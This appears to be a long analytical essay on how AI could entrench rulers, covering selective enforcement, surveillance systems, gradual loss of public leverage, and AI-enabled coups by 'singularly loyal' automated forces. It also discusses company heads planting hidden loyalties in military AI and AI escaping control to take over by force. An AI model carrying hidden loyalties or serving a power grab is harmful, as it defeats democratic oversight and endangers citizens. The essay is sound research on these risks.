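Ruining opponents can be harder to reverse than changing a law, because the opponents may never return. The Russian government took the television channel NTV from its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky. It prosecuted the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had supported the liberal opposition, and forced the sale of his company. In Hungary, government pressure led independent media outlets to close or sell to Orbán's associates. A later parliament could repeal a media law quickly, but rebuilding a newspaper requires journalists who have not moved to other careers,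 readers who still trust it, and an owner willing to risk the same treatment as the last one.

Kaufman compares V-Dem's liberal democracy scores from before backsliding with those from 2024 in about a dozen countries that had removed the leader responsible. Only Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova had regained or passed their earlier level. Poland's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44, then rose to 0.62 within about a year of the change of government, regaining nearly half of what it had lost. Poland's reforms were harder to undo than to make, as a ratchet requires, but the government that made them was not entrenched, because voters removed it.

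### What AI adds

In terms of Grillo and colleagues' framework, AI could make it easier for an incumbent to attempt a step, raise the opponents' cost c, and lower their chance of success q.

Haggard and Kaufman note that the public found Hungary's 2011 electoral changes hard to understand. AI systems could help a government write many such laws quickly and keep each one just within existing precedent. In the earlier example, the president could take twenty half-unit steps instead of ten full ones. Opposing the last step would prevent only 4.9 units of harm on average, compared with 9.5 before, while c, the burden of each fight, would still be 10. Opponents could lower c by using the same systems to analyse bills and prepare legal challenges, but they can't automate mass demonstrations, and courts can hear only a limited number of cases, so the net effect is uncertain.

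*Selective enforcement.* Most businesses and charities have broken some tax or registration rule. A government that wants to harass its critics can enforce these rules against them alone, as Hungary's did when it used registration and auditing requirements against civil society groups. The number of trained inspectors limits how many organisations it can pursue. Software that searches everyone's records for violations would largely remove that limit, leaving officials to decide whom to charge. Many of the charges would be legally sound, so a court that examined each case separately might have no grounds to dismiss it.

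*Surveillance.* Police in Moscow already use facial recognition to detain protesters. The city introduced a system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for protesting. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. Detaining a few known organisers in advance makes opposition harder for everyone who would have joined them.

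Sania and colleagues compared Sfera with five other systems: licence-plate cameras made by the US company Flock Safety, British police vans with live facial recognition, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam called SlimmeCheck, the Israeli military's targeting system Lavender, and a policing platform in Xinjiang, China. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to purchase, testing, launch and current use. They then looked for features that supported six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they act.

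They found similar features in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected considerable differences. Police could often search data that other agencies had collected for other purposes, and users could ignore the safeguards. Flock Safety, for example, requires officers to record why they are searching its data, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to check. The features also did not depend on highly capable models. The Xinjiang platform gathers data with advanced cameras, but according to investigators it used simple rules to decide whom to detain.

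This is good evidence that governments do not need frontier AI to make repression cheaper, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the systems are in a democracy. Sania and colleagues relied on public sources and chose systems that already fitted a published description of AI-enabled authoritarianism. They left the question of what prevents such systems from causing authoritarian outcomes for later work. Their cases suggest that this question matters, because Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, though four of the other five systems were still expanding.

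In terms of Luo's model of autocratic power, tools like these mostly help a ruler approach an existing limit. They make opponents easier to find and punish, but the government still needs police officers to make the arrests.

### How often backsliding democracies survive

Brownlee and Miao (2022) report in *Why Democracies Survive* that most democracies that begin to backslide do not become dictatorships. Of the 30 countries they identified as backsliding between 2000 and 2019, 22 remained democracies. They also found no measured backsliding before 20 of the period's 28 democratic breakdowns, although more than half of those 20 were takeovers by elected leaders. Either these leaders moved quickly, or the measure missed their earlier steps.

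In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used several datasets, some going back to the nineteenth century, and found that the recent rate of backsliding was not historically unusual. Elected incumbents now end more democracies than soldiers do, but he attributes this to a steep fall in military coups. He estimates that the risk of breakdown is extremely low in a country as rich and as long democratic as the United States. He acknowledges that this forecast holds only if the same causes continue to operate as in the past.

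Kaufman replies that this optimism is reasonable but incomplete, because it is based only on how many democracies collapse outright. Many others suffer serious damage and, as the recovery scores show, do not fully recover. Twelve of the 24 backsliding countries on his updated list became autocracies, including Hungary, which was classed as a surviving democracy in the original list of sixteen. In that original list, none of the five countries that began as liberal democracies, with strong courts and well-protected rights, had become autocracies, while eight of the eleven weaker democracies had. Brownlee and Miao themselves cite a study in which more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how to measure backsliding.

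Voters may still be able to remove a leader who has badly damaged a democracy. In *Prof. Corrales*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, the political scientist Javier Corrales says that backsliding leaders often rig elections heavily in their own favour but still hold them, and that opponents can win.

Wealth is the best protection Brownlee and Miao find. They estimate that an average democracy with an income of $1,000 per person has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. At $10,000 the chance is 75 per cent, and at $20,000 it is 97 per cent. These figures exclude income from oil and similar resources, which does not protect democracy in the same way. Kaufman cites Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's explanation that development creates private companies, a large middle class and an organised working class, all with resources that a leader cannot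 easily control. If income came mainly from automated production under a few owners, it might protect democracy much less.

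## Loss of public leverage that nobody plans

Orbán and Putin took deliberate steps to gain more power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a ratchet that works without anyone seeking power. Companies and ministries replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better at the job, and as a side effect ordinary people lose the means to pressure their government. A ruler can then become impossible to remove without doing anything more to entrench himself, because the public can overcome less resistance than before.

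Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do the work institutions depend on, which limits how badly anyone can treat them. The second way is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

### How employers, audiences and governments come to need people less

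In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money and takes business from competitors that keep their staff.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how automation can go further than the companies would like. Suppose replacing one worker saves a company 20 but costs its industry 60 in sales because the worker has no wage to spend. If two equal companies share the market, each loses 30 in sales for every worker it replaces, so neither automates. If ten share it, each loses only 6, so they all automate, and together they lose 60 for every 20 they save. More competition makes the problem worse. The example ignores the costs of switching to AI, and the loss would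 be smaller if the workers found other income.

The losses are hard to reverse partly because people prepare for them. Students avoid professions they expect AI to take over, and employers stop training beginners. A government that later wanted people back in those jobs would find few who could do them.

Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI systems produce and circulate much of what people read and watch. David Duvenaud, a co-author, gave 80,000 Hours an early example of a cultural force that nobody planned. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, so many users had grown attached to it that the company gave way. Duvenaud accepts that these users were not disempowered, since they got what they asked for.

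Governments need people to keep the economy running, as well as to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Protesters can therefore put pressure on a government by disrupting the economy. Duvenaud suggests that Canada ended its pandemic lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because people had to get back to work. He also recalls the truckers who drove to the capital to protest against a vaccine requirement and honked there for weeks. In an automated economy, he says, nobody will have a truck to protest with.

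Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence runs in both directions. The state can restrain companies, for example, but companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Even successful state intervention gives the government more power over the public. A government that supports people who have lost their wages gains control over their income, and one that protects them from harmful AI content gains control over what they see.

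### When the state lives on AI profits

Most governments now raise most of their money from people who work and spend. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only about 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. As AI does more of the work, more income goes to the owners of the AI systems, and a government that wants to maintain its budget has to tax those owners instead. This shift in income can happen without mass unemployment. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), income can move from workers to owners as machines take over tasks, even though everyone keeps a job.

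A government gains less by investing in its citizens when AI competes with them for work. Suppose it spends 10 on somebody's education, which raises that person's lifetime earnings by 50. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back 15, a profit of 5. If competition from AI reduces the gain in earnings to 10, the government gets back only 3 and loses 7.

Mistreating people also costs a government less when less of its revenue comes from their work. Suppose a crackdown reduces what citizens produce by a tenth, because some strike and others emigrate. A government that raises 80 per cent of its revenue from their work loses 8 per cent of its budget, while one that raises only 10 per cent that way loses 1 per cent.

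The arrangement is also hard to leave. A government that restricted AI companies would lose the money that pays for schools and benefits, and people who live on those benefits would have reason to object. A government funded this way has lost a financial reason to educate its citizens, but it need not become hostile to them. It may go on educating them because voters insist or because ministers think it right.

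### What oil-rich states show

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government relies largely on income from oil or similar resources. The "resource curse" refers to two separate claims, that such countries stay poor and that they stay autocratic.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the units of text that AI systems process, conflates the two. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. More generally, *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) combined 402 estimates from 33 studies and found little overall support for the claim that natural resources slow growth. About 40 per cent of papers on the subject report a negative effect, 40 per cent no effect and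 20 per cent a positive one.

The claim about autocracy has better support. Ross's (2013) review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2008) had disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Because oil states may differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, they followed individual countries over time, and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy.

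In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, which by then reached back to 1800. They concluded that there may have been no oil curse before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s seized profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. Lall (2017) used a better method of handling missing data and found support for their conclusion. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools the results of many studies, also finds a negative link between oil and democracy, though its strength varies considerably between regions and institutions.

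If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A country could automate most of its economy while the profits went to shareholders abroad. Its citizens would lose their leverage as workers, but its ruler would gain no independent income. The closest parallel to an oil state is a country whose government taxes or owns a large AI industry. A government needs that same income to support people who have lost their wages.

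Most of this research is about why autocracies last rather than whether a new source of income could bring down an established democracy. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) come closer to the second question in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and remains a democracy. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that likens AI to oil, objects that Norway and a country like Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

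Autocracies with similar oil wealth also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Yet infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was 109 per thousand in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two, argue that autocrats with oil money share it when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them while it has reason to fear them. AI could remove that reason too if it replaces soldiers and police.

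### Who would be entrenched

The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could extend to rulers. If AI systems ran a country and nobody directed them, the result might be a disaster, but no ruler would be entrenched. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects competition to force whichever party is in office to disempower the population, and that one party staying in office forever is not his main fear. Parties could then keep replacing one another while elections decided less and less.

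Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that the people at the top would lose control. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he assumes that developers have solved alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. He argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reason to protect their position, and that honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. He therefore expects power to concentrate among officials, executives and owners of capital. His rough guess is that a future in which every human loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

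People at the top may not always keep control. Duvenaud points to the British monarchs, who kept their title while Parliament gradually took over their decisions. A president who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts might lose power in the same way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that ownership does not guarantee control. He expects many owners to let their systems act independently, because those who stop to check every decision will lose to those who don't.

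But an owner can hand over daily decisions and keep the power to take them back. As Davidson notes, the owner could compete by telling his AI systems to earn as much as possible without ever consulting him, and the money would still be his. Competition gives him a reason to delegate the work but no obvious reason to give up ownership.

Who holds power then depends on whether anyone can still overrule the systems. A president directs them if she can reject their plan, have them carry out a different one, and reliably find out whether they did. If she can't, she is a figurehead, and removing her would change little. If some people keep that ability while the public has lost its leverage, they are entrenched, even if none of them intended it. They may still depose one another, as a dictator's allies can in Svolik's model. Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening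 of the public followed by a coup or some other fast seizure of power, which the earlier losses would make easier.

### Votes, property and redistribution

The most common objection is that people will still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct money to those who lose their jobs. Davidson thinks that even if AI systems earned their own income, governments could easily tax it at more than 50 per cent. Governments would also have many redistributive policies to choose from, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares for economies ranging from one in which AI is only a tool to one in which it does all essential work. Mass automation would hurt a majority of voters, so a party that offered to compensate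 them should do well.

Mowshowitz, who is otherwise more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that people's influence comes from paying taxes. Many citizens pay no income tax and can still vote. In his view, rulers make concessions because people can strike, rebel or stop working.

Redistribution can replace lost wages, but people who live on government payments have no labour to withhold. Votes remain powerful as long as governments that lose elections leave office, and one reason they leave is that soldiers, officials and workers might refuse to serve them if they stayed. Votes would therefore lose some of their power if the public lost all its other leverage.

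The history of the vote supports this, though not conclusively. Like Tilly, von Knebel (*Tearing at the Seams?*, 2026) traces the vote largely to what rulers needed from their people, and notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. But many democracies have since abolished conscription without taking anyone's vote away. People can defend a right long after the original reason for granting it has gone, although in these countries the state still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

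Taxing AI may also be harder than Davidson suggests. Von Knebel cites the political scientist Carles Boix's argument that governments cannot tax capital heavily if it can easily move abroad. The owner of a data centre can't move it but can build the next one elsewhere. The United States or China could probably still tax its own AI companies heavily, but a small country that did so alone might drive them away.

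Some proposals try to protect people before they lose their leverage. *Position* urges governments to pass a tax on AI early, while they still have a reason to. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money, so an early law helps only if people can still defend it. Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital. People would have to keep it invested and could withdraw only the returns. Their incomes would no longer depend on each year's budget, and opponents of the government would have money of their own.

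Capital is still only as safe as the courts and police that protect it. Duvenaud compares future human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose their property. The aristocrats' example is better evidence that owners can fall behind than that their property would be confiscated, and a fund that owned shares in the whole economy would avoid much of the danger of falling behind.

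People may also fight back. Duvenaud expects many of those without jobs to become full-time activists. Since their work would no longer add to the total available, one group's gain would be another's loss, and he thinks governments would restrict protest to keep order. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that the pressure to restrict protest would outweigh the public's interest in defending its rights. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives. That timing would help those who resist, because they would still have jobs and could strike.

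### AI advisers and rival states

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions. A delegate could read every bill and warn a voter about the small changes that matter. Davidson thinks that giving everyone a delegate would fix many of the problems of overseeing an automated government.

Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but doubts that governments would allow it. An AI system that served citizens faithfully would help them organise an effective protest, so a government might keep fully obedient systems for itself and let the public have only restricted ones. Companies might also prefer to sell AI that flatters its users. Davidson finds this possibility coherent but unlikely, partly because AI systems have to be truthful where people can check them, and may therefore be truthful elsewhere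 too. Even perfect advice can only help people use whatever leverage they have, and it cannot replace the power to strike if nobody needs their work.

Rivalry between states has often helped ordinary people, because a ruler who neglected them risked falling behind his rivals. Duvenaud cites an account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe in which Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers, although the elites disliked the idea. Von Knebel cites a study which found that countries' income per person rises by about 20 per cent after they become democracies. Rivalry should keep limiting the loss of public leverage as long as people can do valuable things that AI cannot.

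Once AI does those things better, the same rivalry works against people, because spending on their welfare leaves less for chips or weapons. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competing states have to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about a game theory reply that found two rival powers can reach a stable balance in which both still spend heavily on welfare. Davidson also expects cooperation to be feasible, since only a few states lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. But a truce would only free up money, and whether rulers spent it on their citizens would still depend on what those citizens could do if they didn't.

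## Automated security forces as a decisive capability

People who have lost their jobs can still protest in large numbers, and a ruler then depends on his security forces (the military, police and intelligence services) to disperse them. Machines that did this work and obeyed only him are the most obvious candidate for a single decisive capability. In Luo's model, they would raise π, the limit of a ruler's power.

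Soldiers can stop a ruler without a mutiny by arriving late, misunderstanding an order or guarding a door badly. They also act on what they expect other soldiers to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid a bloodbath, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army already supports them. Some gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. In an established democracy, the same tendency makes a coup harder, because each officer expects the others to obey the law.

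### Seoul, December 2024

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. His opponents held a majority in the National Assembly, enough to end martial law, so he had to keep them from voting. The judge who later convicted him of insurrection cited evidence that troops had orders to blockade the Assembly and detain senior politicians, as JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026) reports. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had also called the special forces commander and told him to break down the door and drag out the lawmakers.

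According to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, the lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal the martial law decree. Yoon's cabinet then had to lift it, only hours after it was imposed.

Yoon did have accomplices. His police chief sent hundreds of officers to keep lawmakers out of the main chamber, and the Constitutional Court removed the chief for it a year later, as Newsday (2025) reports. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) describes an earlier plan in which Yoon sent drones into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon and his former defence minister to 23 years each for this, and the former head of military counterintelligence to ten. Weeks after the Assembly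 impeached him, Yoon also used the presidential security service to resist arrest.

The plan failed further down the chain of command. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by a vote of eight to none (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). The court held that the Assembly was able to vote in time because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

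Some observers mainly credit the citizens. In The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, the Stanford lecturer Daniel Sneider points first to how quickly and massively civil society reacted. But the crowd's role is hard to separate from the troops' restraint. A crowd can help lawmakers into a building only if the troops outside are unwilling to use whatever force is needed to stop it, and troops find it easier to hold back when thousands of people are watching.

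The trial court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 after finding that he had meant to establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, as Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports. The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026), and prosecutors want the death penalty.

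Machines that obeyed Yoon would probably have blocked the door, but he would still have had to decide how much force to use. A president unwilling to order a massacre is no more dangerous with robots than with soldiers, except that he no longer has to worry whether they would carry out the order.

### Forces that obey one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their report for Forethought that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. AI could replace those soldiers with "singularly loyal" systems, which put one person's orders above everything else. A head of state who commanded enough of them could seize power without persuading anybody.

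A democracy might still buy military AI that obeys its commander even when an order is illegal. Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure to make military AI follow the law as well as its commander, but a head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and can ask for obedience on respectable grounds. Citing a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues note that today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Once there is no operator, somebody has to build the ability to refuse illegal orders into the machine itself. Generals may not want a weapon that can refuse their orders on constitutional grounds, especially when the law is unclear. In a war, or when one seems close, a government may deploy the machines before deciding whether they should be able to refuse.

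A machine that follows the law may follow it too literally. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might justify a coup with a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to obey the president.

Loyal machines would also help a ruler after the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. A government with enough capable AI could replace the people who refused. It could also replace the people who had helped it take power, which would help entrench it because soldiers who have carried out one coup can carry out another. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

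The Forethought report also describes other routes by which people besides presidents and generals could take power. The head of an AI company might give military systems a hidden loyalty to himself that inspectors fail to find. A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else might take control of some of an army's machines and disable others. Somebody with exclusive access to advanced AI and automated factories might secretly build a private force, which would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons. All these routes require one group to be far ahead of everyone who could detect or resist it.

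### How much of an army has to be automated

A ruler could seize power long before his whole army was automated. Davidson and colleagues point out that small groups of soldiers have often been enough to carry out a coup when the rest of the army stood aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers staged the 1981 coup in Ghana. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, though French troops restored him within days.

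Partial automation could give a ruler enough force to seize power even if most human units would refuse to help. Suppose that a seizure needs 20 per cent of a country's total force, and that 10 per cent of human units would obey an illegal order to take part. Let s be the share of total force that machines supply, and assume that every machine obeys the ruler. He can then count on all the machines and a tenth of the human force, or s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.9s. This reaches 0.2 when machines supply about 11 per cent of total force.

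More generally, if a seizure needs a share F of total force and a share h of human units would obey, the automated share needed is (F − h) / (1 − h).

| Force a seizure needs (F) | Human units that obey (h) | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None |
| 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first row describes a traditional coup, which needs no machines because enough soldiers will join it. The second is closer to a stable democracy, where no unit will take part in a coup, though a small force might be enough if nobody opposed it. Such a country may seem very safe, yet automating only a twentieth of its forces could make it vulnerable.

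Nobody has measured F or h, and h depends on the order given. In Seoul, soldiers and police officers obeyed the order to go to the Assembly but did not do enough to stop the vote. F depends on what everyone else does. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of the forces if the other 90 per cent were AI systems that did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that machines must stay out of politics could therefore make a coup easier, since they would not defend the government either.

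The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every machine obeys the same person. If half the machines answer to other commanders who would refuse, the ruler needs an automated share of 25 per cent instead of 11. If he controls only 30 per cent of the machines, he needs a share of 50 per cent, and if he controls 20 per cent, he would have to automate the entire army. Who commands the machines may matter more than how many there are, and several proposed safeguards for military AI are based on this idea.

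A national average can also understate the importance of automated forces. Coups usually happen in the capital, so only the forces that can get there in time matter. A president whose army is 2 per cent automated might have all of the automated units in his personal guard.

The force available to the ruler rises steadily with s. Any sudden change comes from how people react. Singh argues that soldiers join the side they expect to win, so a ruler with more machines should also find more soldiers willing to obey. If every ten percentage points of automation made another 5 per cent of human units willing to obey, the automated share needed for a seizure would fall from 11 to about 7 per cent.

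Keeping power takes more force than seizing it. At an automated share of 11 per cent, the units that would refuse the ruler's order still make up 80 per cent of the country's total force. They could remove him if they acted together, and he survives only while each of them waits for the others. With the original figures, machines would have to supply about 44 per cent of the total force before he had half of it and could match all of those units at once. Between 11 and 44 per cent, a seizure might succeed, but opponents might still reverse it. A ruler in that position has good reason to order more machines and disband regiments as quickly as he can. This count wrongly treats all units as equal and leaves out the people who keep the machines working.

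### How far automation has gone

The US military was far below these levels in late 2026. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), a former company commander describes a force of more than two million troops with about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its aircraft, ships, tanks and guns, which are physically secured and usually not connected to the internet. Even the drones that the military calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI built for particular tasks, rather than the leading AI companies' general-purpose models. Someone has to switch on a small drone, and a crew has to load a large one onto a catapult and launch it. Automating 11 per cent of a force of two million would mean replacing about 220,000 people.

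Police forces have automated the search for suspects, as in the systems Sania and colleagues compared, but officers still make the arrests. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that this seriously limits surveillance, because the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. Better surveillance may even lead to more orders for them to disobey. Armed drones would not completely solve the problem, because they can kill a protest organiser but cannot search his flat or hold him for questioning.

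### Why hard power is difficult to seize

Steckler thinks people who fear that AI systems will escape human control and overthrow governments by force underestimate how much would have to happen first. The AI would have to take over existing weapons, manufacture its own, or persuade or frighten armed forces into standing down. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

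An AI could capture an army only after the army had replaced most of this equipment with technology that is still theoretical, and armies change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler accepts that each obstacle could be overcome, but argues that together they make a takeover improbable, and that people would become more alert to the danger during the years it took.

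The arithmetic behind this is sound as long as the obstacles are independent. If a takeover needs five things to happen and each has an even chance, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. But one event can remove several obstacles together. A long war against a rival with better drones might push an army to buy autonomous weapons, connect them to one another and shorten the chain of command within a few years. Steckler's cavalry example also fits, because the Second World War got rid of horses within a few years after two decades of peace had failed to.

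A ruler also avoids some of the difficulties that an escaped AI would face. He already commands the arsenal, so he doesn't have to break into it. He can buy autonomous weapons openly through the defence budget, give the first ones to his own guard, and choose officers who won't object. He can also order other units to stay in their barracks.

A leader who wants to automate his security forces still depends on slow procurement and reluctant bureaucracies. Davidson and colleagues expect millions of AI researchers to speed up military technology so much that rival countries will feel forced to deploy it. But faster invention may not lead to faster adoption. The US military kept using floppy disks for decades after better storage existed. A US president can win only two elections and might leave office before the machines arrived. Delays matter less to a dictator who has thirty years ahead of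 him, and a small country has far less equipment to replace.

### Dependence on engineers

Even a ruler who automated his security forces might only replace one group of guards with another. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by a political scientist and a security technologist, examines why dictators want to automate their subordinates and what would go wrong if they did. Capable generals and officials are useful to a dictator but also best placed to overthrow him. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal but mediocre subordinates and accept bad government.

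AI seems to offer a solution, because a dictator could use it to watch his subordinates or replace them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises and extends the essay, describes a Chinese monitoring system called Zero Trust. The system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials disliked it so much that local governments began to roll it back in 2019. Replacing subordinates looks safer, since an AI system has no career or family to protect and no reason to join a conspiracy.

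Gunitsky and Schneier reply that somebody still has to build, maintain and retrain the system. A ruler cannot judge this work himself, so he comes to depend on a few engineers whom he understands less well than his generals. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. The engineers would decide which threats the ruler heard about and which people the police arrested. If a rival challenged him, as the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged Vladimir Putin in 2023, they could delay a warning by a few hours or let a recognition system fail. They could bring him down without attacking him, as the original Praetorian Guard brought down Nero by abandoning him for a rival.

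Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that rulers already see the danger of losing such people. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their companies from taxes. It gave IT workers further exemptions when it mobilised reservists that September. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to please the whole profession, because it cannot know in advance which few engineers it will need. The episode shows that skilled people can bargain with a dictator, though most did so by leaving, and none of this weakened Putin's hold on power.

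The protection the engineers would offer depends on how the ruler organises them. Suppose that 20 engineers can each disable the system alone, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to. The chance that at least one is willing is 64 per cent. If the ruler puts them in ten pairs whose members must act together, the chance that both members of any pair are willing falls to about 2.5 per cent. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, but a crisis that turned one against the ruler might turn them all. Still, militaries have long guarded nuclear weapons with two-person rules, and a dictator could use the same method. He could also pay each of 20 engineers far more than he could pay each soldier in an army.

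Ordinary citizens would have little influence over these engineers. Soldiers come from the population they police and have relatives in the crowd, but a small, well-paid technical staff may live apart from everyone else. Its members could also depose one ruler and install another. Control by a few engineers would check the ruler, but it might not make the government more answerable to the public.

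### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Most autocracies cannot build frontier AI, so they would have to rent it. Gunitsky's main example is the United Arab Emirates, where the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. A ruler who relied on such a system would depend partly on the US government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

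Dictators may accept this dependence because foreign guards have few local allies and little prospect of ruling the country themselves. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard for this reason. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to create a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A foreign AI supplier could leave a ruler defenceless at short notice, but it would be less likely than his own generals to replace him.

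The government that could switch off a dictator's systems must also be willing to do so, and it may prefer him to his opponents. His subjects would then gain nothing from his dependence on it. He can reduce the risk of a shutdown by buying from rival countries, or by running a model that its developer has published for download, which no foreign government can switch off remotely. He would probably have to accept a less capable model, and he would still need chips and spare parts. Foreign suppliers of AI models are hardly a check on the United States and China, which have their own leading AI companies.

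### Machines that maintain themselves

Gunitsky and Schneier's argument about engineers holds only while AI systems need people to maintain them. Gunitsky expects this to continue for the foreseeable future, though he says a prominent AI researcher told him the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to replace their human researchers once AI can do AI research, perhaps leaving only a few senior leaders with access to the best systems. At that point, a ruler who had already replaced his soldiers with AI could dismiss his engineers too.

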